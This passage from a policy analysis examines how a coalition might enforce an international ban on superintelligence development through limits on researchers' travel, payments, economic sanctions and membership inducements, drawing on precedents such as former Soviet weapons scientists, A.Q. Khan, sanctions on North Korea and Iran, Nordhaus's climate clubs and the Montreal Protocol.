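Beijing introduced these controls to compete with the United States, but it could quickly use them to keep researchers away from holdouts. The controls would also make a ban harder to verify, because a government could use them to stop scientists from taking up the draft's offer of asylum, and because a team that never travels might be obeying the ban or working on a secret project.

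### The right to leave

Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

A state may pass laws that restrict the right to leave where this is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. Preventing human extinction would surely be a good enough purpose, but it would be harder to show that stopping a particular researcher from leaving is necessary. The UN committee that interprets the covenant said in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets.

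The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in 2006, under a different treaty. A man who had once done secret work at a rocket design bureau wanted to visit his sick father in Germany, and Russia refused him a passport for foreign travel. The court pointed out that he could have passed on what he knew without leaving the country. This objection is even stronger for AI, because an engineer in Toronto can supervise a training run in another country over the internet. A government would do better to forbid the work itself, wherever the person is, and to keep travel bans for people it has specific reason to suspect.

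American courts would probably insist on something similar. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that citizens' liberty includes a right to travel abroad, but in 1981 it let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. The government could use the 1981 precedent against an individual who was openly recruiting for a forbidden project, but it would be a weak basis for stopping 5,000 people from travelling abroad.

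Article 12 can also help the coalition, because a holdout that bars its own researchers from leaving breaches their rights. Members can offer visas to anyone who gets out. The draft offers asylum only to people who report violations, so an engineer who simply wants a better job would need a broader scheme.

### Former Soviet weapons scientists

Governments faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were suddenly poor. Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them.

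In 1992 Congress passed the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, which offered up to 750 visas, a limit Congress later raised to 950, to scientists with expertise in weapons or other high technology. The main effort, however, was to pay scientists to stay where they were. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994 and funded civilian research by former weapons scientists at their own institutes. The center supported tens of thousands of people before Russia withdrew in 2015.

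The feared exodus of scientists never happened, although recruiters tried. The American Prospect repeats the journalist David Hoffman's account of how the authorities stopped a busload of Russian scientists at the airport on their way to North Korea. At least one expert did work for a government of concern. Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, advised Iran on explosives in the late 1990s. He has said that his work in Iran had nothing to do with weapons.

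The best evidence on whether the money helped is a survey of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, reported in Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among the rest, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Ball. The conference paper of the same title adds that Russian grants did not reduce the share.

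The summary's numbers are slightly inconsistent. Half the sample had Western grants, so shares of 12% and 25% should average 18.5%, but the summary gives an overall figure of 21%. A larger problem is that the grants were not awarded at random. The scientists who won them may already have had better prospects or more Western friends, which would have made them less tempted by Iran. Rejected applicants would be the fairest comparison. They made up 12% of the sample, but the summary combines them with people who had never applied.

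The sample also missed the most important people, the scientists in the Russian nuclear ministry's institutes. The ministry refused to let the researchers in, so they surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could relate to weapons. The programme under study also paid for the survey, and scientists who said they would consider a job in Syria might not have moved there. Still, scientists who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing to go than the others, and most respondents favoured some control over weapons researchers' right to work abroad. AI researchers who understood the reasons for a ban might also accept limits on themselves.

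The comparison may also understate how hard it would be to stop researchers from moving to holdout states under a superintelligence ban. North Korea and Iraq were unpleasant places to live and had little serious science to offer, but an AI holdout could be France or a rich Gulf state. Under the plan for middle powers to start a ban alone, it could be the United States, and the coalition would have to stop its own researchers from moving to San Francisco. London would be especially vulnerable to losing researchers, because many of those there already work at a laboratory owned by Google.

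### Centrifuge designs and chip recipes

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 at a Dutch company that worked on centrifuges for Urenco, a European uranium enrichment consortium. The company had him translate technical documents, which gave him access to its partners' most advanced designs. At the end of 1975 he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not return. He had copied the designs and knew which companies sold the parts. Pakistan was enriching uranium within a few years and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

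Dutch officials had become suspicious of Khan before he left and had moved him to less sensitive work. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. A coalition's intelligence services might be tempted to leave a suspected researcher free for the same reason.

Khan probably saved Pakistan years of trial and error, but he did not build the bomb by himself. Pakistan had already decided to get one, employed many other capable engineers, and bought much of the equipment from European companies. His AI counterpart would be someone who left with a laboratory's training code and the records of its failed experiments. Searching for copied files would do more to stop such a person than questioning everyone about what they remember.

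He was also a foreigner going home, and travel restrictions work worst in that case. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, slightly more than had taken them in the United States. India was another large source. If India stayed outside a ban, the United States could hardly forbid thousands of Indian engineers to return to their families.

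Chipmaking has had a milder version of the Khan case. Liang moved from TSMC to Samsung, which then caught up with TSMC surprisingly quickly, and he later joined SMIC. Scher and colleagues would monitor chip companies rather than individual engineers, because a small group could not build a chip factory in secret. Liang's career suggests that it is also worth monitoring engineers who could move to a holdout that already has a chip industry.

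### Paying researchers or punishing them

Paying people to stay would be cheap. Giving all 5,000 technical staff at the top companies $500,000 a year would cost the coalition $2.5 billion annually, about the value of the servers in the alleged Bangkok smuggling scheme. Many would earn less than before, and a holdout state could outbid the coalition for any one of them. But someone with a comfortable income, interesting work and children at school would need a very good offer to move abroad and risk arrest.

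Payments also have problems. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2007 that more than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed under a similar American programme for ex-Soviet weapons experts had never claimed weapons experience. An AI programme would attract the same kind of applicant. It might also keep a large group of experts together and in practice, which would help any member that later wanted to leave the ban.

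Coercion can drive away the people it is meant to keep. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had applied for US citizenship when the US government revoked his security clearance in 1950 because it suspected him of being a communist. He tried to leave, but officials kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go to China in 1955, where he led the missile programme. The Australian Institute of International Affairs cites Song-Chun Zhu as a recent example in AI. He left the University of California for a lavishly funded institute in Beijing in 2020, after coming under suspicion in the United States.

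The institute's article suggests conditions that a government could attach to funding for a researcher's training or equipment, such as a cooling-off period before certain jobs or a duty to report later employment. A coalition could put similar terms in the contracts of researchers who accept its money. Criminal penalties would still be necessary for the few who refuse every offer, and the threat of them may deter people more if they have something to lose.

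The need for these restrictions should be greatest in the first years of a ban. A researcher who leaves on the first day can bring a holdout up to the frontier. If the parties have really stopped the banned work, one who leaves ten years later will know little that the holdout has not already found out.

### If AI systems do the research

Restricting researchers' movement can hold back AI development only if the research depends on people, and the laboratories' own reports suggest that it is becoming less dependent on them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

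Both claims have caveats. Anthropic's figure covers work under human supervision, and the company used its own models to do the rating. OpenAI's people still set the priorities, and its agents needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. In an independent test in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

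If AI systems keep improving, a holdout could do without most of the 199 people on DeepSeek's author list. It might still need a few who can choose the right questions and recognise a bad answer. The coalition would then have fewer people to watch, but losing any one of them would matter more, because one person could direct hundreds of agents. Once the systems can choose the questions too, restrictions on researchers will achieve very little.

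However, automated researchers need chips. A holdout with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need all of them to run the roughly 600 copies of an open-weight model mentioned earlier. Each copy can work on many problems at once, but the chips running it cannot be used for training or experiments. Foreign companies' models would be more capable, but the coalition could cut off access to them.

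## Economic sanctions on states that refuse

Withholding chips, researchers and AI models directly slows a holdout's project. A coalition could also pressure the government behind the project by damaging parts of its economy, including parts unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues would reserve economic sanctions for states that still refuse to join after being offered milder incentives.

### What a coalition could impose

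The mildest penalty is a ban on a holdout's AI services. Members would order app stores, internet providers and cloud companies to stop carrying them. Governments can do this quickly, as India showed in June 2020 when it blocked TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. The holdout's AI companies would lose many customers, but a military project could continue without them.

An asset freeze stops a government, company or person from using property under members' jurisdiction. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia continued its war in Ukraine, funded partly by oil sales to China and India.

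Exclusion from dollar payments does wider damage. When a Brazilian company pays a Turkish one in dollars, the money usually moves between accounts at American banks, and the US government can order those banks to refuse the payment. The dollar is on one side of nearly 90% of the world's currency trades. A country cut off from dollars can still trade, but it has to find partners who accept another currency and often has to give them a discount.

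Secondary sanctions are penalties on third parties that trade with a sanctioned state. A bank in Dubai may break no local law by serving an Iranian customer, but the United States can still cut it off from dollars. Any large international bank would drop the customer under that threat, but a bank with no American business has less to lose. In 2012 the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun over its dealings with Iran, and the bank kept handling Iranian trade.

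Under the middle-power plan, the United States would be one of the most likely targets of sanctions, and it controls the dollar system. The coalition could close its own markets to the United States, but it could not threaten to cut foreign banks off from the dollar system.

### No other bloc to turn to

Sanctioned governments usually survive by finding another powerful country to trade with. Cuba relied on Soviet aid for three decades under an American embargo, and Iran has sold most of its oil to China in recent years. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) analysed sanctions from the First World War to 2000. Episodes in which a major power helped the target lasted more than 13 years on average, and the others less than six. Outside help can prolong an episode, but the book cautions that a long episode also gives a helper more time to appear.

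If the United States and China imposed sanctions together, a holdout would have no other trading partner of comparable size. The Chinese government would itself have to police banks like the Bank of Kunlun. Russia could still offer oil, grain and weapons, but its economy is little more than a tenth the size of China's.

The nearest precedent is the embargo that the UN imposed on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Almost every country took part. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) reports that two sanctions researchers told Congress that December that such sanctions had historically needed one to two years to work. A US-led coalition went to war in January 1991, with Iraqi troops still in Kuwait. The embargo then continued for 12 years to make Iraq disarm, but by 1999 its supporters were badly divided. Iraq lost its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons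 programmes in that time, though inspectors were also in the country destroying them.

### How often sanctions succeed

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 34% of the 204 observations they studied. These came from 174 cases, some of which they split because they had several targets or aims. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a result of 9 or more as a success, so both scores had to be at least 3.

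Sanctions with modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded in about half of cases. Those meant to weaken a country's military potential succeeded in 31%, and those seeking other major policy changes in 30%. Making a government give up superintelligence would be at least as hard as either. Sanctions also worked less often against autocracies (28%) than against democracies (47%), and less often against adversaries (19%) than against friends (46%).

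Pape re-examined 115 cases from an earlier edition and rejected 35 of its 40 successes. He concluded that direct or indirect force had decided the outcome in 18 of them. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear. That left five successes, or 4% of all cases. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to suffer for their country's policies, that modern governments are good at replacing lost imports, and that rulers can shift the costs onto their opponents.

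Much of this disagreement is about how to count cases that also involved force, and the later edition's figures support Pape on military goals. Sanctions meant to weaken a country's military succeeded in seven of the 14 cases where senders also used military or covert action, but in only two of the 15 where they did not. The sample is small and includes both world wars, which are weak evidence about a peacetime embargo.

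Pape's 4% success rate for economic sanctions does not apply to chip controls. He counts a measure as an economic sanction only if it aims to change a government's political behaviour by making the country poorer. A strategic embargo instead denies an adversary particular goods that its military needs, so it can succeed even if the government never changes its policy. An embargo on AI chips would work in the same way.

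### Threats that nobody has to carry out

These studies deal almost entirely with sanctions that governments actually imposed. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that this leaves out most of the successes. A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions will concede as soon as it is threatened, provided it believes the threat, and no sanctions follow. If it would rather suffer them, it refuses, and the sanctions that follow will probably fail.

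Threats over security are often secret, so Drezner studied 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where the law usually makes threats public. The United States won significant concessions in 66.7% of cases when it only threatened sanctions, and in 41.7% when it imposed them. No government's survival depended on its import barriers or fishing methods, but a government might believe its survival depends on superintelligence, so threats would probably work less often against a superintelligence project.

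Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found a similar pattern with nuclear weapons. He analysed countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, using a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and examined the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes in detail. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress wrote it into law. Since then, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way, but they have deterred countries that depend on the United States for trade or protection from starting one. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

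A made-up example shows how all these findings can be true at once. Suppose 20 governments are tempted by a banned project, and 16 of them depend heavily on trade with the coalition. A credible threat of sanctions deters 15 of the 16. The sixteenth doubts the threat and starts work, then gives up when the coalition imposes sanctions. The four governments that don't depend on this trade go ahead despite being sanctioned. Counting only imposed sanctions gives one success in five attempts, although the policy has stopped 16 projects out of 20. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the governments that sanctions would hurt most tend to give in to the threat and so drop out of the sample.

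Case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan in Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), suggest that a credible threat of sanctions can halt an existing nuclear programme if the state depends on the United States and had previously underestimated the risk.

Sanctions may not be the only reason nuclear weapons spread more slowly. Bell (2023) lists them among several American policies that helped, including control over supplies for civilian reactors and cooperation with the Soviet Union. Even if sanctions were the only reason, stopping 16 projects out of 20 would be a major success for non-proliferation but not enough for a superintelligence ban, whose members would have to stop the other four some other way.

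### North Korea

The UN Security Council, with China's vote, first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, days after its first nuclear test. The early sanctions mainly targeted arms, luxury goods and particular companies. In 2017, after more tests and again with China's vote, the council banned North Korea from exporting coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited its fuel imports and told other countries to send North Korean workers home.

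The sanctions cut North Korea's exports from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to under $250 million in 2018, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank in both 2017 and 2018. But the heaviest sanctions came more than ten years after the North's first nuclear test, when it had already made much of the investment needed to become a nuclear power. It kept building weapons, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads by early 2025.

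North Korea also found income that a trade embargo does not block. UN investigators reported in 2024 that they were looking into 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies since 2017, worth about $3 billion. In February 2025, according to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. At that year's prices, the theft would have paid for more than twice the imagined holdout's 20,000 H100-equivalents. A sanctioned government may therefore be able to afford a dangerous AI project, and the coalition would have to rely on keeping it from getting chips.

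A UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea until Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. Britain has since accused Russia of helping North Korea evade the sanctions and of using North Korean ballistic missiles in Ukraine, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). The sanctions remain in force, but a group of countries including the United States, Britain, France and Germany now has to monitor them without the UN.

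### Iran

The UN imposed sanctions on Iran from December 2006, but over the next seven years the country went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. Much stronger measures came in 2012. The United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil, though it exempted countries that cut their purchases. The European Union stopped buying the oil altogether, and SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, disconnected many Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear work in November 2013 and a full agreement in July 2015.

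Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and stopped using about two-thirds of its centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. It agreed partly because of the sanctions, but also because Iranians had elected a president who wanted an agreement and the United States had accepted that Iran could keep enriching some uranium. A coalition would find it hard to offer a holdout a similar compromise, because that would mean tolerating a smaller superintelligence project.

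President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. European governments wanted their companies to stay in Iran, but most large companies left for fear of losing access to the American market. Hufbauer and colleagues had written in 2007 that threatening third parties to win their cooperation against Iran had never been effective, a judgement that now looks out of date. The threats hurt Iran's economy but did not produce a better agreement, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

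CNAS (2019) drew on this and other cases to warn that Washington had repeatedly punished adversaries even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes, and that this would make sanctions less useful in future. A government has little reason to give in if it expects to be punished either way. A coalition would therefore need to convince a holdout that sanctions would end once it joined.

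The 2015 deal also included a snapback procedure to stop a permanent member of the Security Council from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a participant in the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany began the process in August 2025. On 19 September only four of the council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the UN's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, and the sanctions returned eight days later.

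Russia and China have never accepted this. Russia told the council in March 2026 that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by breaking the deal themselves (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*). It also says the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

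The two countries have also made the sanctions harder to monitor. They rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts, and in September 2026 they vetoed the renewal of its mandate. The National reported that the committee in charge of the sanctions still had no chair and could not do any work. Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions themselves, but it could not make two of Iran's most important partners enforce them.

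### Sanctions take years and training takes months

The first UN sanctions on Iran came almost nine years before the 2015 deal. Even the much harsher measures of 2012 took well over a year to produce the interim agreement. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successful sanctions aimed at weakening a country's military lasted 6.2 years on average, and failed ones lasted 11.7.

The hypothetical holdout with 20,000 H100-equivalents could match the largest known training run of 2025 in under ten months, and could do so seven times in a row in the time an average successful sanctions campaign takes. Such runs might be too small to produce superintelligence. But on the earlier estimates for 10^28 FLOP and progress of 3× a year, even a holdout with 10,000 chips could finish a successful run in a little over four years, about two years before sanctions would, on average, succeed.

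Sanctions by a US–China coalition might work faster than average because they could do far more damage. Targets lost an average of 3.3% of national output when sanctions succeeded and 1.6% when they failed, excluding the extreme case of Iraq. Hufbauer and colleagues advise imposing heavy sanctions at once, since gradual pressure gives the target time to find new suppliers and rally support at home.

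The coalition would also have to impose sanctions early. MIRI's draft mentions them only as a step before protective action, and by then the holdout may already have started training. Members could instead agree to impose sanctions automatically when a state refuses inspections or collects thousands of unmonitored chips. Like early military action, automatic sanctions would hit some states that had no dangerous project.

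Exporters in member states would also object to sanctions. American law required sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998. The next year, Congress allowed the president to waive many of those sanctions, which protected American farm sales and other contracts.

### Which governments have enough to lose

Hufbauer and colleagues measure a target's dependence by averaging the sender's share of its exports and its share of its imports. In attempts to weaken a country's military, this figure averaged 37% in successes and 21% in failures. Here are rough values for the United States and China combined, based on goods trade in 2024:

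| Possible holdout | Share of exports | Share of imports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 38% | 34% | 36% |
| Russia | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| India | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| France | 12% | 18% | 15% |

These shares are only a guide, because trade dependence was rarely a significant predictor of success in the study's fuller statistical tests. The shares also leave out finance and military protection. The MIRI Technical Governance Team claims that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the two powers, which fits South Korea much better than France.

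South Korea would probably give way to a threat. It relies on American troops as well as both export markets, and American pressure helped end its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s. The United Arab Emirates is also exposed, because its currency is tied to the dollar and it buys its AI chips from American companies.

Almost all of Russia's figure comes from China. Chinese trade has helped Russia withstand Western sanctions since 2022, so losing it would hurt Russia severely. But Russia grows its own food, produces its own energy and has an autocratic government, so it might hold out for a long time.

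France does more than half of its trade inside the European Union, which sets trade policy for all its members. The coalition could not put tariffs on French goods alone without a dispute with the whole EU. If the other EU countries had joined the ban, they might help persuade France, but ending trade with France would hurt their own companies.

India's figure is close to the average for failures, and recent experience suggests that pressure would work slowly. In August 2025 the United States doubled its tariff on many Indian goods to 50% because India was buying Russian oil, and India kept buying it for months. Chinese pressure might work even less well. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) found that governments concede less when they expect frequent conflict with the country threatening them. Because India and China have a border dispute, India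 would have to consider what China might demand after a concession.

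## Inducements to join and trade rules that favour members

Sanctions would put much less pressure on France or India than on South Korea, so a coalition would probably have to offer such states inducements as well. Scher and colleagues mention two, security and access to AI infrastructure. For poorer countries, the MIRI Technical Governance Team would add technical help to the cost-sharing described earlier. Computing power, at least, would be easy to provide. Giving 50 countries the use of 20,000 H100-equivalents each, as many as the imagined holdout owned, would take a million in all, or about 4% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026.

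Members could use those chips to run existing models and to train specialised systems, such as software for self-driving cars. A health ministry that wants help reading X-rays would lose little by joining. CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States support such useful applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. CNAS wants America to be the preferred supplier, but the same offer could help a ban.

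Renting out computing power would be safer for the coalition than supplying chips that a departing member could seize. But it would appeal less to a government that remembers how the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's best models.

Security is the hardest benefit to use as an inducement, because outsiders would get much of it anyway.

### Free riding and the climate club

A ban that works protects everyone, including people in countries that never joined. A government could therefore keep its own laboratories open while others pay for inspections. Economists call this free riding, and it is a common reason treaties on shared problems attract few members or require little of them.

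Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, measured the problem for carbon emissions. In the simplest version of his model, a country acting alone counts only the damage that it suffers itself, so it sets a carbon price of

share of world output × worldwide damage per tonne of carbon dioxide

If each tonne emitted does $25 of damage, a country with a tenth of world output charges its companies $2.50 a tonne. Given the actual sizes of national economies, the average price is about 12% of the price that would be best for the world.

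Treaties without penalties barely improve on this. As a group of countries grows, its members agree on a higher carbon price, so each would save more by leaving while the others kept the price in place. If the countries in the model are identical, only groups of two or three hold together.

A club avoids this problem by offering a benefit that it can withhold from non-members. In Nordhaus's climate club, the benefit is trade. Members set a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from outsiders. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with tariffs from zero to 10%.

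No region joined when there was no tariff. A 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains at $12.50 and $25 a tonne, and a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them at $50. For example, with the other rich countries already in the club at $25 a tonne, joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year if there were no tariff. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out, because it would avoid the tariff and collect it from non-members.

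When the club's target carbon price was $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff on non-members did not bring in every region. With medium tariffs, most regions preferred to pay the penalty, and the average carbon price ended up lower than when the target was only $50. A government that hopes to win the race to superintelligence would see a ban as more like the $100 target. A 4% tariff would have cost the United States about $16 billion a year if it stayed out of the club, roughly 0.1% of its output at the time. Few leaders would give up a decisive advantage over their rivals to avoid so small a loss.

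The model also measures success by averages. With a carbon price of $50 a tonne and a 6% tariff, the club still gains $228 billion a year even though two regions stay out. Two holdouts with enough chips could defeat a ban on superintelligence. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he would rewrite world trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but a large holdout might well retaliate anyway.

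### Three clubs for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would pass if its laws met minimum safety standards and its regulators enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips.

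Aviation is the model for trade rules that favour members. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if the country's safety oversight falls below international standards, so governments that want their airlines to fly to the United States have a good reason to comply. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. But governments usually sign trade treaties because they want the trade, so the finding may not apply to a ban on superintelligence.

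Trager and colleagues' most useful idea is to make enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with uncertified states would lose its own certificate. Governments would otherwise prefer to leave punishment to others, because punishing a violator normally hurts the punisher too. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could collapse if a large market left. It also covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its army worked on superintelligence.

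*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) relies more on rewards. The United States and its democratic allies would lead the club, and the countries that gain most from AI would owe the others a share of the benefits. This could include subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, or cash. Recipients would have a large say in what they got. A state that broke the safety rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

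O'Keefe warns that a badly designed reward could let a state leave the club and keep the chips and models it had received. China might also offer developing countries technology with fewer conditions. If China builds its own chip industry, a club without China would be much weaker.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement offers states one inducement to join, permission to import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips. These make up only about one in 400,000 chips, so trade in ordinary electronics could continue. Belfield expects members to enforce the rule out of self-interest, because a "compute haven", like a tax haven, would undercut companies that accept regulation. He concedes that big buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent the limits.

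| Proposal | What members get | What outsiders lose | Frontier AI for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | open markets for AI products, help with monitoring, shared safe AI | sales of AI products to members, and probably chips | allowed under licence |
| O'Keefe | access to models, computing power, technical help or cash | chips, large-scale cloud computing, high-risk models | allowed if it meets safety standards |
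| Belfield | large imports of the best chips | those chips | allowed under certified regulation |
| Scher and colleagues | supervised chips, existing models, technical help | chips, chipmaking equipment, sales of AI services to members | forbidden |

The last column shows the main difference between these clubs and a ban. All three clubs offer an ambitious state a supervised way to build frontier AI, whereas a ban would have to attract that state without such an offer. For example, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence for training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI's draft would forbid.

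The United States came close to running such a club. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers, giving close allies the best access to chips and adversaries almost none. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping some form of tiers, treating partners such as India and Israel better, and using chips to make deals with states that Washington and Beijing both court. This could make sense as trade policy, but if India and Israel already had better access to chips, the countries backing a future ban might have less to offer them for joining.

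### How India joined the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It combines trade penalties with generous help, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The original text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required parties to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop importing listed products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A further rule banned exports of the chemicals to non-parties from 1993. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply with the limits on their own use if they stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person a year, according to the text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette.

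India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because rich countries had caused nearly all the damage to the ozone layer, India had recently built its own CFC industry, and it feared that Western companies would own the patents on the substitutes. China also stayed out. The two countries used only a few per cent of the world's CFCs, but they had about two billion people. If both had reached the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used nearly 600,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the world used in 1986.

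In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in June 1992, six months before the ban on exports to non-parties took effect. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay India $82 million to end its CFC production by 2010, and India stopped in 2008.

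India's decision to join does not show whether the money or the trade rules mattered more, because both were changing at once. South Korea, which also joined in 1992, is a better test of the trade rules because its main worry was that its manufacturers would lose export markets for cars and refrigerators.

Nordhaus leaves payments between countries out of his model because any division of the gains invites a new deal. If three countries share gains of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The Multilateral Fund left less to bargain over because it paid for documented costs under common rules. A ban could cover inspections and lost chip sales in the same way, since accountants can estimate those costs.

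Universal membership did not end cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for about five years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China had accepted money to close its CFC plants. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

### Civilian nuclear technology

The AI clubs copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of inspections for peaceful nuclear technology, with chips in place of uranium.

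The treaty's near-universal membership is weaker evidence that the exchange works than it appears, because most members never got the largest benefit on offer. Only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations. Many members joined because they had no plans for a bomb and wanted their neighbours to be bound as well, or because an ally pressed them.

For many years, states lost little by staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Until 1992, most supplier countries would sell a non-party a reactor if it accepted inspections of that reactor alone. About 140 states had joined by 1990, before the suppliers as a group began to insist on inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities.

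The help may also have spread the means to build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they faced a security threat. Other scholars disputed this, and most countries that received help never sought a bomb. Nicholas Miller later found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to get nuclear weapons.

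Trager and colleagues cite Fuhrmann's work when they warn that less advanced states may use an international AI body to learn technical secrets. Training a member's engineers to run large clusters could be more dangerous than letting them rent one, because the coalition cannot take back what it has taught them.

### Trade in chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 treats non-members more strictly than members. Members may not sell non-members the chemicals that are most useful for weapons. In 2000 they also stopped trading with non-members in a second group, which has some commercial uses. They may sell non-members a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, only if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals are for peaceful purposes.

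These rules helped persuade the United States to join. Its chemical industry's main trade association warned that staying out could cost companies up to $600 million a year in exports, and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. The Senate voted 74 to 26 to ratify, five days before the treaty took effect. Import rules for AI could have a similar effect in France, where companies such as Mistral might press their government to join if they would otherwise lose customers abroad. But the treaty allowed the trade that the American companies were protecting, while a ban on superintelligence would forbid the most ambitious part of an AI company's business.

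By 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties. Four UN members remained outside it: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, so offering it access to industrial chemicals does not address its objection.

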